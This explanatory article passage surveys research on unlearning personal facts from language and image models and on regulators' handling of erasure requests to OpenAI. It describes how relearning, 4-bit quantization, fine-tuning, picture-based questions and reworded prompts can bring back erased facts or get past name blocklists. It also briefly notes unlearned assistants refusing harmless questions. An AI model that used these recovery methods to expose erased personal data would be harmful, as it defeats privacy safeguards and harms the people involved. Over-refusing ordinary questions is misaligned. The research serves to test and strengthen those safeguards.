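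A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts were removed. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some of the facts might not uncover the rest.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) answer the objection differently in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, by comparing speeds. They trained one small model (100 million weights) on English and Korean text, and another on the English text alone as the retrained reference model for forgetting Korean. They then trained the first model to copy the second one's predictions on both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

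Judged by its answers, the first model had completely forgotten Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean text, it learned the language much faster than the second model, which had never been trained on any. They got the same result with multiplication and division. Both models started with almost the same behavior and received the same training, so the difference in speed must come from something left in the first model's weights.

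These experiments tested whole skills in tiny models, so they don't show how much faster a large model would relearn one fact about a person. They do show that answers alone are not enough to judge unlearning, because a model could match the reference model on every TOFU question and still retain what it had supposedly forgotten. The formal definitions with ε and δ are stricter because they compare the models themselves.

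### Rounding the weights

Companies often quantize a model, which means storing its weights at lower numerical precision, so that it needs less memory and costs less to run. Quantization can undo unlearning, even though it requires no training and no knowledge of what the company removed.

Suppose the stored weights have to be multiples of 0.05, and unlearning has moved one weight from 0.110 to 0.115. Both numbers round to 0.10, so the edit disappears. In the simplest method, the step between permitted values is:

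step = largest weight in the group / 2^(N − 1)

*N* is the number of bits per weight. If the largest weight is 0.4, then 4 bits give a step of 0.4 / 8 = 0.05. With 8 bits the step is 0.4 / 128, or about 0.003. The old weight then rounds to 0.109 and the new one to 0.116, so the edit survives the rounding.

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether rounding a model's weights restores knowledge of BBC news articles or Harry Potter books that it had unlearned. They used versions of gradient ascent and NPO that also protect the retain set. At full precision, the models kept an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Rounding to 4 bits raised this to 83 percent, while rounding to 8 bits changed little.

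The table shows how much of the news articles' wording the models reproduced, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 40.8 | 34.2 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 0.3 | 0.1 | 33.2 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With both models rounded to 4 bits, the NPO model reproduced almost as much of the erased material as the original model did. Gradient ascent alone kept the material from returning only because it had damaged the model so badly that the model also scored zero on the knowledge it was meant to keep. More sophisticated rounding methods gave nearly the same results, and the team reports similar failures on RWKU, the benchmark of famous people.

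Zhang and colleagues suggest making larger changes to the weights, but only in the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. On the Harry Potter books, this reduced an NPO model's score for reproducing the text at 4 bits from 66.0 to 0.0. The model's score on related knowledge it should have kept also fell, from 53.2 to 43.2. They warn that the results depend heavily on the settings.

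In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) studied models that learn and unlearn through small matrices added to weights already stored at 4 bits. When they simulated rounding those matrices to 4 bits as well, accuracy on forgotten TOFU authors rose from 2.8 to 26.2 percent for models unlearned with gradient ascent, and from 0.8 to 15.1 percent for those unlearned with gradient difference, the most thorough method before rounding. The effect did not appear when they merged the matrices into the main weights before rounding. Recovery through rounding therefore depends on how a company stores its changes.

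Khan and Sohel also conclude that 8-bit rounding is harmless, because every method then had zero accuracy on the forgotten authors. That conclusion is hard to accept, since four of those methods had left more than half of the answers intact at full precision. The simulated rounding may have broken the models' answers.

Their own method trains the model to forget at both full and 4-bit precision. It kept accuracy on the forgotten authors below 5 percent at every precision they tested, and they certify such models as durable. But accuracy on the authors the model was supposed to remember also fell to about 4.5 percent, compared with more than 50 percent for the other methods. A company that used this method to erase Anna would therefore also erase nearly everyone else.

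Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, edit only a few layers so that more of the changes are large enough to survive rounding. For each layer, they divide the strength of the training signal from the forget set by the strength of the signal from the retain set, and edit the layers with the highest ratios. If the model hasn't forgotten enough, they edit another layer.

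On a Llama model with 1 billion weights, this version of gradient ascent reduced the memorization score from 58 to about 30 at full precision. Zhang and colleagues' method reduced it to 21 but hurt performance on the retain set more. Ranjan and colleagues report that at 8 and 4 bits, their method still preserves other knowledge better than its rivals and also suppresses memorized text better. They don't claim a formal guarantee of erasure.

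### Why the facts come back

Erased facts can come back partly because unlearning changes the weights very little. Developers keep the changes small to avoid damaging the model. The size of each training step depends on a number called the learning rate, which is at most 0.00001 in the main unlearning benchmarks. Meta trained Llama 3 8B with a rate of up to 0.0003, 30 times as high.

The small size of the changes explains why rounding can erase an edit, but not why further training reverses it so easily. Xiao, Xu and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026). They recorded the vectors that the MLPs in Llama-3.1-8B produced for the texts to be forgotten, and looked for the directions in which these vectors varied most. A few directions, the dominant components, accounted for most of the variation, while each of the many others, the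 minor components, accounted for very little.

Unlearning mostly moved the vectors along the dominant components. When the researchers then retrained the model, the vectors moved back. They measured this for each component as:

recovery = movement back during relearning / movement during unlearning

It was often above 90 percent for dominant components and much lower for minor ones. Using a simplified model of training, Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula:

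recovery ≈ 1 − e^(−cσ²T)

Here σ² is the variation along the component, *T* is the number of relearning steps, and *c* is a constant. If *cσ²T* is 3 for a dominant component, relearning reverses 95 percent of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variation, *cσ²T* is 0.03, and relearning reverses only 3 percent.

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) converted the dominant directions for a set of biology texts into words and got common English words and broad subject terms. The minor directions responded to much more specific content. For the newspaper report about Anna, the dominant directions might represent German, local news and crime, while the details that identify her would be spread over minor ones.

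If so, most unlearning methods change features that the report shares with countless other texts. This harms the model's other abilities, and later training on similar texts restores those features and the charge with them. When Sondej and colleagues simulated relearning, about 34 percent of the weight change they analyzed fell in the 50 most dominant directions. For ordinary unlearning methods, the share was 33 to 41 percent.

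This is the best current explanation of why relearning works so well. It also fits the finding that a model can relearn from text that doesn't contain the answers, since such text shares its dominant directions with the text the model forgot. But the main measurements come from texts on hazardous subjects, and nobody seems to have checked whether a model's knowledge of one little-known person has the same structure.

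### Methods built to resist recovery

Xiao and colleagues used their explanation to develop a method called minor component unlearning. It subtracts the dominant components from the model's vectors before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training acts mainly on the minor ones. They added it to two existing methods, RMU, which pushes the vectors for text to be forgotten toward a random direction, and MLP Breaking, which pushes each MLP's output away from its original value. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the weight updates.

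They tested these combinations using Deeb and Roger's design, which retrains the model on some facts and tests it on others. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous computer-security knowledge. The original model scored 57.6 percent, and guessing would score about 25 percent.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU with minor component unlearning | 28.8 | 53.9 |
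| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and minor component unlearning | 25.9 | 31.6 |

The best combination kept accuracy close to guessing even after relearning and barely affected the model's general knowledge. Most of the improvement came from CIR, and minor component unlearning achieved very little without it. The other tests covered hazardous biology and the years of historical events, so there is no evidence yet on facts about people.

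Sondej and colleagues do have such evidence for their method, RepSelect. It goes through the forget set once and adds up the weight changes that would make the model worse at predicting that data. It then finds the strongest directions in this total, usually 512 of them, and multiplies each one by λ_min / λ, where λ is the direction's strength and λ_min is the strength of the weakest of these directions. A direction 100 times as strong as the weakest therefore keeps 1 percent of its size. RepSelect then applies the remaining change to the weights in a single step. The run takes 5 to 20 minutes.

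One of its five tests used facts about real people from RWKU. The researchers avoided invented people because models had been found to lose freshly learned facts more easily. They used 801 examples for unlearning, 400 others for relearning and a further 164 for testing. They ran the test on three models, the largest with 15.7 billion weights.

Across all models and datasets, RepSelect reduced the probability of the right answers after relearning 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five common methods did. Putting up to ten examples of the removed content in the prompt barely helped recover it, and relearning designed to defeat RepSelect worked no better than ordinary relearning.

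These ratios probably make the difference look larger than it is. Every method had to stop as soon as it changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a small fixed amount. Some of the other methods had achieved almost no reduction by then, so a reduction forty times as large can still be modest. RWKU also covers only famous people. Even so, this is the most relevant result so far for someone who wants a company to remove facts about them from the weights, because it tests whether retraining brings back knowledge about real people that the model learned in its original training.

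Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, offer a different kind of assurance. Their method, MASC, compares the next token of a forgotten text with the model's most likely alternatives. It stops training once the right token no longer dominates at most positions. If the right token has a probability of at most ρ at a share 1 − α of the *T* positions, then the probability of the whole text is at most:

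ρ^((1 − α)T)

For example, if the limit is 0.5 and holds at 45 of 50 positions, the model has less than a 1 in 35 trillion chance of reciting the text. This limit on verbatim recall is useful, but it applies only to the exact weights and prompt, so it no longer holds after relearning or rounding changes the weights. Di Gennaro and colleagues present MASC mainly as a faster way to unlearn, and they test it on news, books and TOFU's invented authors.

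Lee and colleagues first apply an ordinary unlearning method. They then use distillation, training a new model from random weights to copy the unlearned model's predictions. The new model picks up the old model's remaining behavior without the knowledge that is still in the old weights but no longer affects its predictions. In their tests with Korean and arithmetic, distilled models relearned the removed skills much more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model retrained on filtered data.

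Training a new model is expensive, so they also tried a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights θ by mixing in random noise *N*, and then repairs the model through distillation:

new θ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

A higher α destroys more of the old weights, so the model needs more repair. β sets the strength of the noise. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched full retraining in resisting relearning and used 60 to 80 percent as much computing power. The team also tested it on hazardous knowledge, but not on facts about people.

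No company would spend that much on one request. But developers already distill large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and they could run unlearning for a batch of people first. The new model would still learn anything that remained in the old one's outputs. If the company had overlooked the charge when assembling Anna's forget set, the new model would learn that too.

### Hosted models and released weights

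If the company keeps its weights private and offers only a chatbot, Anna mainly has to worry that users will recover the erased facts by asking questions. Any user can reword a question, ask for trivia or add background to the prompt. The company can add a filter as a second barrier.

Outsiders can't read the layers of a hosted model, although an auditor might get permission to. But outsiders may be able to retrain the model, because some providers let customers fine-tune their models through an online service. Hu and colleagues point out that relearning could also be done through such a service. A provider could reduce the risk by applying its filters to customers' fine-tuned versions.

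The company can also bring facts back by accident. Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on unrelated tasks can undo unlearning, so a routine update might restore the charge months after the company told Anna it was gone. Quantization can cause a similar problem. If an engineer checks the model at full precision but the company serves a 4-bit version to save money, users may get answers the engineer never saw. The company would have to test the version it serves and repeat those tests after every update.

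Once a company releases a model's weights, anyone with a suitable computer can use every recovery method in these experiments. Many people who download a model round its weights to 4 bits so that it fits in memory, and this could restore removed facts by accident. The company can't repair downloaded copies if someone later finds a better way to recover the facts.

Robust unlearning therefore helps most if the company applies it before it first releases the weights, because people can keep the original download.

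## Faces and likenesses in models that handle images

Anna Brandt's practice page also has a portrait of her, captioned with her name. If a company trained an image model on that page, the model might draw her face for anyone who types her name. An assistant that reads pictures might name her from an uploaded photograph.

### How an image generator learns a face

Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, software mixes random noise into a photograph:

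noisy image = √a × photograph + √(1 − a) × noise

Here *a* is between 0 and 1, and a lower value means more noise. The model receives the noisy image and the photograph's caption and predicts the noise. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the noise it predicts at each step, guided by the user's prompt.

The model may memorize Anna's portrait closely enough to produce a near-copy. It may also learn to associate her name with her face, or learn how her name should change a picture. In the last case, the noise it predicts with "Anna Brandt" in the prompt differs from the noise it predicts without a prompt, and this difference is a direction that moves the picture toward her face. The model can use this direction to draw her in places where nobody photographed her. If it has learned none of this, it will still draw a plausible woman, much as a text model makes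 up an answer.

### Copied photographs

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, looked for near-copies of training images in the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model. It has 890 million weights and was trained on 160 million images, or fewer than six weights per image, so it can't have stored most of them. The team took the captions of the 350,000 most-repeated training images and generated 500 pictures from each, using different starting noise, which normally gives different pictures. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the team suspected a memorized image and compared them with the training data.

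"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" reports 109 near-copies of training images generated by Stable Diffusion, 58 percent of them photographs of a recognizable person. Given only the name "Ann Graham Lotz", an American evangelist, the model reproduced her Wikipedia portrait almost exactly. Most of the copied images appeared at least 100 times in the training data, but the search concentrated on repeated images and would have missed others.

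The team therefore also tested the models on the images that differed most from the rest of the training data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of the 10,000 most unusual ones. Google's Imagen, which has 2 billion weights, reproduced 3 of 500, each of which appeared only once in its training data. It also reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most-repeated images. A model like Stable Diffusion 1.4 probably wouldn't copy Anna's portrait, but a larger model can sometimes memorize a photograph from a single copy.

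These counts leave out many recognizable likenesses. When the team prompted Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, the image clearly showed him, but it wasn't counted because it didn't closely match any training image. Anna might object to such a picture of herself as much as to a copy of a training photo.

### Neurons for people

The link between a name and a face is easiest to study in CLIP, an OpenAI model with one network for images and another for text. OpenAI trained both networks on images and captions from the internet so that an image and its caption produce similar vectors. Developers have built CLIP's networks into other systems, including image generators and assistants that accept images as input.

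In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found single neurons in CLIP's image network that respond to a particular person's face, to drawings of that person and to pictures of their written name. Donald Trump was the only person for whom they found a neuron in every version of CLIP they examined. They labeled about 650 images that activated one of these Trump neurons to different degrees. More than 90 percent of the images that activated it most strongly were related to Trump. The neuron also responded, more weakly, to his associates Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

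These neurons resemble the entity cells in language models, but the evidence that they matter for recall is weaker. Yona and colleagues suppressed entity cells and tested which questions the model could no longer answer, while Goh and colleagues mostly recorded which images activated a neuron.

Most people whom CLIP recognizes have no neuron of their own. CLIP represents them with a combination of neurons, and its representation of Pence, for example, partly uses the Trump neuron. Chance partly determines who gets a neuron, but appearing often in the training data and provoking strong reactions seem to help. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that CLIP could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, although the researchers found no neuron for the city. They suspected that the information lay in a direction across many neurons or in something more complex. If CLIP had learned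 Anna's face, it would probably have stored it in one of these ways rather than in a single neuron.

### Erasing a likeness

Researchers have developed methods, known as concept erasure, that change a diffusion model so that a name no longer produces a likeness. One of the standard methods, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), reverses the direction that the name adds. Let ε\*(x) be the noise that the original model predicts for a noisy image *x* without a prompt, and ε\*(x, c) its prediction with the name *c* as the prompt. ESD trains a copy of the model, whose predictions are ε, to minimize:

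‖ε(x, c) − [ε\*(x) − η(ε\*(x, c) − ε\*(x))]‖²

The number η (eta) sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose that at one point in the image, the original model predicts 0.2 without the name and 0.5 with it, so the name adds 0.3. With η at 1, the new target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the name now shifts the prediction as far away from the face as it used to shift it toward the face.

ESD can train on noisy images that the model generates itself, so the company wouldn't need any photographs of Anna. But ESD only changes how the model responds to her name, so it doesn't directly stop the model from drawing her face when a prompt describes her instead.

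Tests of these methods mostly use celebrities. *SELECT* (2025) divides 200 of them into a group to erase and a group to keep, and uses an automatic detector to identify the faces in the generated pictures. If *E* is the detector's accuracy on the erased group and *K* its accuracy on the other, the score is:

2 / [1/(1 − E) + 1/K]

With an *E* of 10 percent and a *K* of 80 percent, the score is about 0.85. One existing method's score rose from 0.82 to 0.88 when the researchers redirected each name to a carefully chosen substitute instead of to "a person". The same change made another method's score slightly worse. A celebrity detector wouldn't recognize Anna, so someone who knows what she looks like would have to test whether she had been erased.

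Erasing one face can also alter others. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) attributes this to facial structure that the model uses for everyone. When an earlier method erased Bruce Lee from Stable Diffusion, pictures of Tom Cruise shifted by 13.1 on a standard measure of change. A new method that separates a person's own features from the shared structure reduced the shift to 5.9 and erased Lee more thoroughly. *EraseSAE* (2026) applies a similar idea to a video generator. It keeps the features of five public figures separate so that erasing one person affects the others less.

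### When the face comes back

As with text models, further training can undo the erasure. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) reports that celebrities erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4 reappeared after fine-tuning on unrelated images. This happened with several erasure methods. Users of open image models often fine-tune them to add a style or a character, so they could restore an erased face by accident.

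Studies of objects and artistic styles found similar results. In *Erased or Dormant?* (2025), light fine-tuning brought back objects that researchers had removed with ESD and with Unified Concept Editing, another common method. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) compared a wider range of methods and found that Van Gogh's style could partly return after DreamBooth, a technique that teaches a model a new subject from a few photographs. The paper's own method, which tries to keep important attention heads stable during erasure, resisted recovery better. So erasure in image generators seems to have the same weakness as unlearning in text models, though the tests on faces mostly involve famous people and older models.

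### Assistants that read pictures

An assistant such as LLaVA, an open model with 7 or 13 billion weights, answers questions about photographs by connecting CLIP's image network to a language model. The image network turns a photograph into vectors, and a small network called a projector converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words.

Unlearning can damage this connection. In *SineProject*, Garg, Saratchandran and Lucey (2025) measured how unevenly the projector's output responds to changes in its weights. During unlearning, this unevenness grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and models began to refuse harmless questions. To prevent this, they keep the original projector weights and add only the sine of each new weight, so every addition stays between −1 and 1. They report that this reduced needless refusals without weakening the unlearning.

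Two benchmarks, CLEAR and MLLMU-Bench, follow TOFU's procedure to test whether assistants that handle images can forget people. CLEAR adds faces to the fictional authors in TOFU. MLLMU-Bench pairs profiles of invented people with pictures, and includes real celebrities to check whether forgetting damages other knowledge.

*OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, October 2026) compared ten methods on MLLMU-Bench, where the models had to forget 10 percent of the people. The table shows some of the results on scales from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The forgetting score combines answers, probabilities and similarity to a reference model that never learned those people's profiles. The last two columns measure only answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the first.

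| Model | Forgetting | Usefulness | Forgetting after 4-bit rounding | Forgetting after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.752 | 0.759 |
| Never learned the profiles | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.768 | 0.760 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.774 | 0.066 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Gradient difference | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.915 | 0.772 |
| NPO | 0.749 | 0.382 | 0.838 | 0.786 |

The first two rows cast doubt on the whole comparison. The model with nothing removed correctly filled in only 13.5 percent of the blanks about the people to be forgotten, compared with 12.5 percent for the reference model, which had never learned their profiles. The first model's answers therefore gave little sign that it had learned the profiles, although it did assign the right answers a higher probability, 0.50 compared with 0.25.

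Chen and colleagues also tested how well different measures distinguish models that trained on the facts from models that didn't. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, accuracy at filling in blanks scored 0.63, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which TOFU also uses, scored 0.99. As with text models, answers alone are a poor guide to whether a model trained on the facts.

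The recovery tests are also hard to interpret. Unlearning by gradient difference survived rounding the model's weights to 4 bits, which has undone unlearning in text models. Relearning lowered the unlearned model's answer-based score from about 0.90 to 0.77, so most of the extra suppression disappeared. But the model that never learned the profiles scored 0.76 after the same retraining, so this result can't show whether old knowledge came back.

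The probing test used simple classifiers to read the information meant to be forgotten from the model's vectors at two layers. A score near 1 means they found almost nothing. The model that had forgotten nothing scored 0.993 and 0.996, and the reference model scored 0.984 and 0.993. The classifiers missed knowledge that the first model still had, so a good score on this test is very weak evidence of forgetting.

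### Forgetting the name but not the face

If the company makes an assistant forget what it knows about "Anna Brandt", someone could still upload her photograph and ask the same questions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, tested this with 250 well-known people, landmarks, films and other subjects. They wrote two versions of each question, one with the subject's name and one with a picture instead. They trained models to forget the subjects using either text alone or text with pictures, and tested them with different pictures from those used in training.

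The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, before and after unlearning with NPO.

| Unlearning used | Questions used | Subjects to forget | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Names | 85.1 → 49.8 | 82.3 → 67.4 |
| Names | Pictures | 82.6 → 71.0 | 80.8 → 68.9 |
| Pictures | Pictures | 82.6 → 45.2 | 80.8 → 66.1 |
| Pictures | Names | 85.1 → 62.9 | 82.3 → 69.8 |

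After unlearning by name, accuracy on picture questions fell by 11.6 points for the subjects to be forgotten and by 11.9 points for the others. The model had become worse at picture questions in general, with no sign that it had forgotten the chosen subjects in particular. In one example that used gradient ascent, it said it wasn't sure when asked for Taylor Swift's birthplace by name, but answered "Reading, Pennsylvania" when shown her picture. (She was born in West Reading.)

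This is strong evidence that unlearning by name mainly blocks one route to the facts. If it had removed the facts themselves, the model should have failed the picture questions too. Liu and colleagues found the same imbalance in a version with 32 billion weights, so it isn't limited to small models.

Unlearning from pictures carried over to names better in Liu and colleagues' tests, but it may not always do so. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, gradient difference raised the answer-based forgetting score from about 0.75 to 0.91 on picture questions, but only from 0.57 to 0.59 on text questions. Chen and colleagues used invented people recently added to the model, while Liu and colleagues used subjects it already knew from its original training, which may explain the difference. The company would therefore have to apply unlearning to both pictures and text, and test both. Unlearning from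 pictures would require photographs of Anna, so she would have to let the company process more of her data to be forgotten.

### A photograph in the prompt

A clear photograph can identify Anna without her name. If a patient photographs her in the street and asks an assistant who she is, a filter that checks questions for her name will not block the request. To block such requests reliably, the company would have to keep a numerical description of her face and compare uploaded photographs with it.

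A user can also supply a likeness that an image generator hasn't learned. With DreamBooth, a few photographs are enough to teach an open model a new face, and some image editors need only one photograph as input. The model then needs only general knowledge of how faces look from other angles and in other light, so even a model retrained without any picture of Anna could produce her likeness.

If the user shares the fine-tuned model online, the photographs may spread further. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes how to recover training images from published fine-tuned models. The company that made the original generator couldn't delete the published models.

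Anna could instead alter her photographs before she publishes them. *ID-Eraser* (2026) changes a picture so that face-swapping software has difficulty extracting the person's identity. In tests with FaceNet, a face-recognition model, the rate of correct identification fell from 59.0 to 19.2 percent. The method can't protect the portrait that others may already have copied from her practice's page.

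## What providers do when someone asks to be erased

Anna Brandt's request is hypothetical, but people have sent real erasure requests to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Complaints and regulators' reports describe how it responded. Because the evidence below is mostly about OpenAI, it is a poor guide to what Google, Anthropic, Meta or Mistral would do.

### Three complaints about ChatGPT

The privacy organization noyb filed a complaint with the Austrian data protection authority on 29 April 2024, after ChatGPT gave a wrong birth date for a public figure and he couldn't access the data OpenAI held about him. Max Schrems, the lawyer who founded noyb, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure.

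The case has moved slowly, according to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The Austrian authority first tried to get the two sides to settle. In June OpenAI replied to the request for access, but noyb considered the reply incomplete. In September the authority decided that the case was not for Austria alone. By January 2025 the case had reached a complaints unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because OpenAI has its main European establishment there. Around the end of 2025, noyb still listed it as pending.

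noyb's *Complaint* (2025), filed in Norway that March, concerns a man who has never been in public life and has never faced a criminal charge. He asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a sentence of 21 years in prison. The story was false, but he does have three sons, and ChatGPT named his real hometown, Trondheim. When he complained, OpenAI sent a standard reply.

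The complaint doesn't show whether the model had memorized the true details. Trondheim is a fairly likely guess for someone with a Norwegian name, but three sons are harder to guess. The model invented the murders, so deleting documents about him and retraining might not have prevented the answer. noyb relies on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, and asks the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model until it describes him correctly. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen asks whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data in the first place.

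The Irish regulator now handles this case too. In November 2026, about 20 months after the complaint was filed, noyb still listed it as pending, with no new entry since June 2025.

The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a third complaint, which was resolved. In June 2023, someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all personal data it had used to train its models, then complained to the Dutch authority about the answer. OpenAI explained that it has no index of the people in its training data. It can search for a specific identifier such as an email address, but such a search doesn't find everything about a person. It searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing.

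The complainant also objected to their data being used for training. OpenAI promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. The record contains no mention of changes to existing models. The regulator closed the case in April 2025, after the complainant did not reply to a message asking whether they were satisfied. By then, more than 21 months had passed since the original request.

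If OpenAI searched for Anna's email address, it might find her practice's page and some directory entries. It would almost certainly miss the newspaper report, since reporters don't usually print the email address of someone facing a charge.

### How OpenAI handles a request

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) gives the most detailed account of OpenAI's procedure. Four Canadian regulators spent three years investigating GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and also considered measures OpenAI introduced later.

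OpenAI first checks that the information relates uniquely to the person asking, for example through an email address or phone number. If someone with a common name asks for access and OpenAI can't make that link, it says only whether the name appears in its training data. It also won't correct or block information without that link. OpenAI gave the regulators no figures on how often it can verify a requester.

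It then weighs the request against the public's interest in the information. It may refuse if the person is a public figure (generally someone with a Wikipedia page), especially if the information concerns something they have spoken about publicly. The regulators did not get enough evidence to judge how well this works.

| Where the information is | What OpenAI does if it accepts an erasure request |
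|---|---|
| Data for future training | Filters out the person's verified information |
| ChatGPT's answers | Puts verified information, such as the name, on a blocklist |
| Weights of existing models | Leaves them unchanged |

One filter checks users' prompts for anything on the blocklist, and another checks ChatGPT's answers. When someone asks for a correction, OpenAI may first try to fine-tune the model, and it uses the blocklist if that fails.

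OpenAI told the regulators that it can't currently remove information from its models' weights, for much the same reasons that researchers give, and that it keeps no record of which data changed which weights. It also said that its models don't contain copies of their training data. This last claim is too strong, because Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of one of the two models under investigation.

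OpenAI has since retired both models. It now uses a tool that detects and masks names, phone numbers and other personal details before training. If the tool recognized Anna's name in the newspaper report, OpenAI would train new models on the report of the fraud charge with her name masked. That would protect her better than anything OpenAI can do after training, and she wouldn't have to ask for it. The regulators saw OpenAI's own evaluations of the tool and noted that the company still keeps the unfiltered data.

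OpenAI can now also block a single detail about a public figure and leave the rest available. This would suit someone like Schrems, whose complaint concerned one date.

The federal regulator decided that the new measures, taken together, give people an adequate way to request deletion. But Canadian privacy law has no explicit right to deletion, so this decision has little bearing on the GDPR. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) also records that the regulators of Alberta and British Columbia disagreed, concluding that OpenAI had trained its models on scraped data without valid consent and that the new measures don't fix this.

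### What OpenAI tests

The Canadian regulators asked OpenAI how accurate its models are about people. OpenAI had never measured this for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. For later models, it pointed to PersonQA, a set of questions about individuals, based on publicly accessible facts, that the models had to answer without searching the web. Accuracy ranged from 15.5 percent for gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI has released, to 70 percent for GPT-4.5.

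OpenAI uses PersonQA to measure how often models make things up. When a model can't search, its correct answers come from its weights, apart from lucky guesses, so its accuracy also indicates how much it retains about people. GPT-4.5's 70 percent accuracy is therefore useful to someone asking questions, but less welcome to anyone who wants the model to forget them.

In some newer tests, a model writes biographies of notable people. On one of these, GPT-5-Thinking had a hallucination rate of 3.7 percent without web access and 1.0 percent with it. These results don't show whether a model still gives out information about a person after an erasure request, and such a test would be unlikely to include a physiotherapist.

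### The names ChatGPT wouldn't say

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT failed whenever it had to write "David Mayer". 404 Media found that typing the name anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, produced the reply "I'm unable to produce a response". The same happened with the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Willison (2024) lists three more affected names: the Australian mayor Brian Hood, the journalist David Faber, and Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority.

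The block affected only the consumer apps. Developers using the same company's models through its programming interface, or API, could get the names. The block was therefore a filter around ChatGPT, and the models could still produce what it hid.

OpenAI didn't explain why most of the names were blocked. Hood and Turley had both complained that ChatGPT made false and damaging claims about them, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* interprets the blocks as a way to avoid legal threats. Some users suspected that David Mayer's name was blocked because of a GDPR erasure request. OpenAI blamed a privacy tool, according to a news report quoted by Mind Matters. It soon restored his name, but the other five stayed blocked, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

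Nobody outside OpenAI could tell which David Mayer the filter was meant to protect. Deccan Herald wrote about a professor of that name who had died, and others thought of David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family. The filter stopped ChatGPT from discussing any of them. If OpenAI blocked "Anna Brandt" in the same way, a florist of that name couldn't get help with a letter signed with her name.

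A name filter also misses descriptions. If a user asks, "Which physiotherapist on Market Street was charged with fraud?", the prompt passes the first filter, but the second catches the answer because it contains Anna's name. If the user instead asks what the physiotherapist on Market Street was charged with, the model can answer "fraud", and both filters miss it because neither the question nor the answer contains her name. Nobody seems to have tested this systematically on the names blocked in 2024.

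The blocks also drew attention to the people they covered. Within days, news sites around the world had published the list and were speculating about why each person was on it. Anna probably wouldn't want her patients to see an error message whenever they typed her name.

### Search, memory and connected accounts

An assistant that searches the web can repeat facts that its model never learned. The Canadian investigators asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions, and GPT-4 disclosed more personal information when it used web search, a feature GPT-3.5 didn't have.

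When someone asks for a correction, OpenAI can also steer the model to search the web whenever a user asks about that person, so that the answer relies on current pages. This could help the Norwegian man, since no genuine news report says that he killed anyone. But it could make things worse for Anna, because the newspaper never updated its article about the fraud charge. A search might bring up the charge and add a link that makes it look reliable. To prevent this, she would have to get the newspaper to correct the article or the search service to stop returning it for her name.

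Stored chat memory works similarly. Some assistants save notes from earlier conversations and add them to later prompts. If a patient discussed the charge with such an assistant, it could mention the charge again months later, even if the company had since retrained the model without Anna's documents. This would affect only that patient's account. Old conversations can also survive in full, and noyb points out that the one containing the false murder story still exists.

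OpenAI fine-tunes its models on some users' chats, so a conversation that mentions the charge can put it back into the weights. The company says it masks personal identifiers first. Users can opt out of this training, but Anna can't do so on the patient's behalf.

Assistants can now read private messages as well. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, warns that people who write to someone with such an assistant probably don't know it can read their messages. Several companies had planned to train models on data from private messages, and the regulator says they have promised not to. The statement doesn't deal with erasing anyone from existing weights. But an assistant connected to a patient's inbox could find an email about Anna's court case, and no change to the weights would stop it from using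 that email in an answer.

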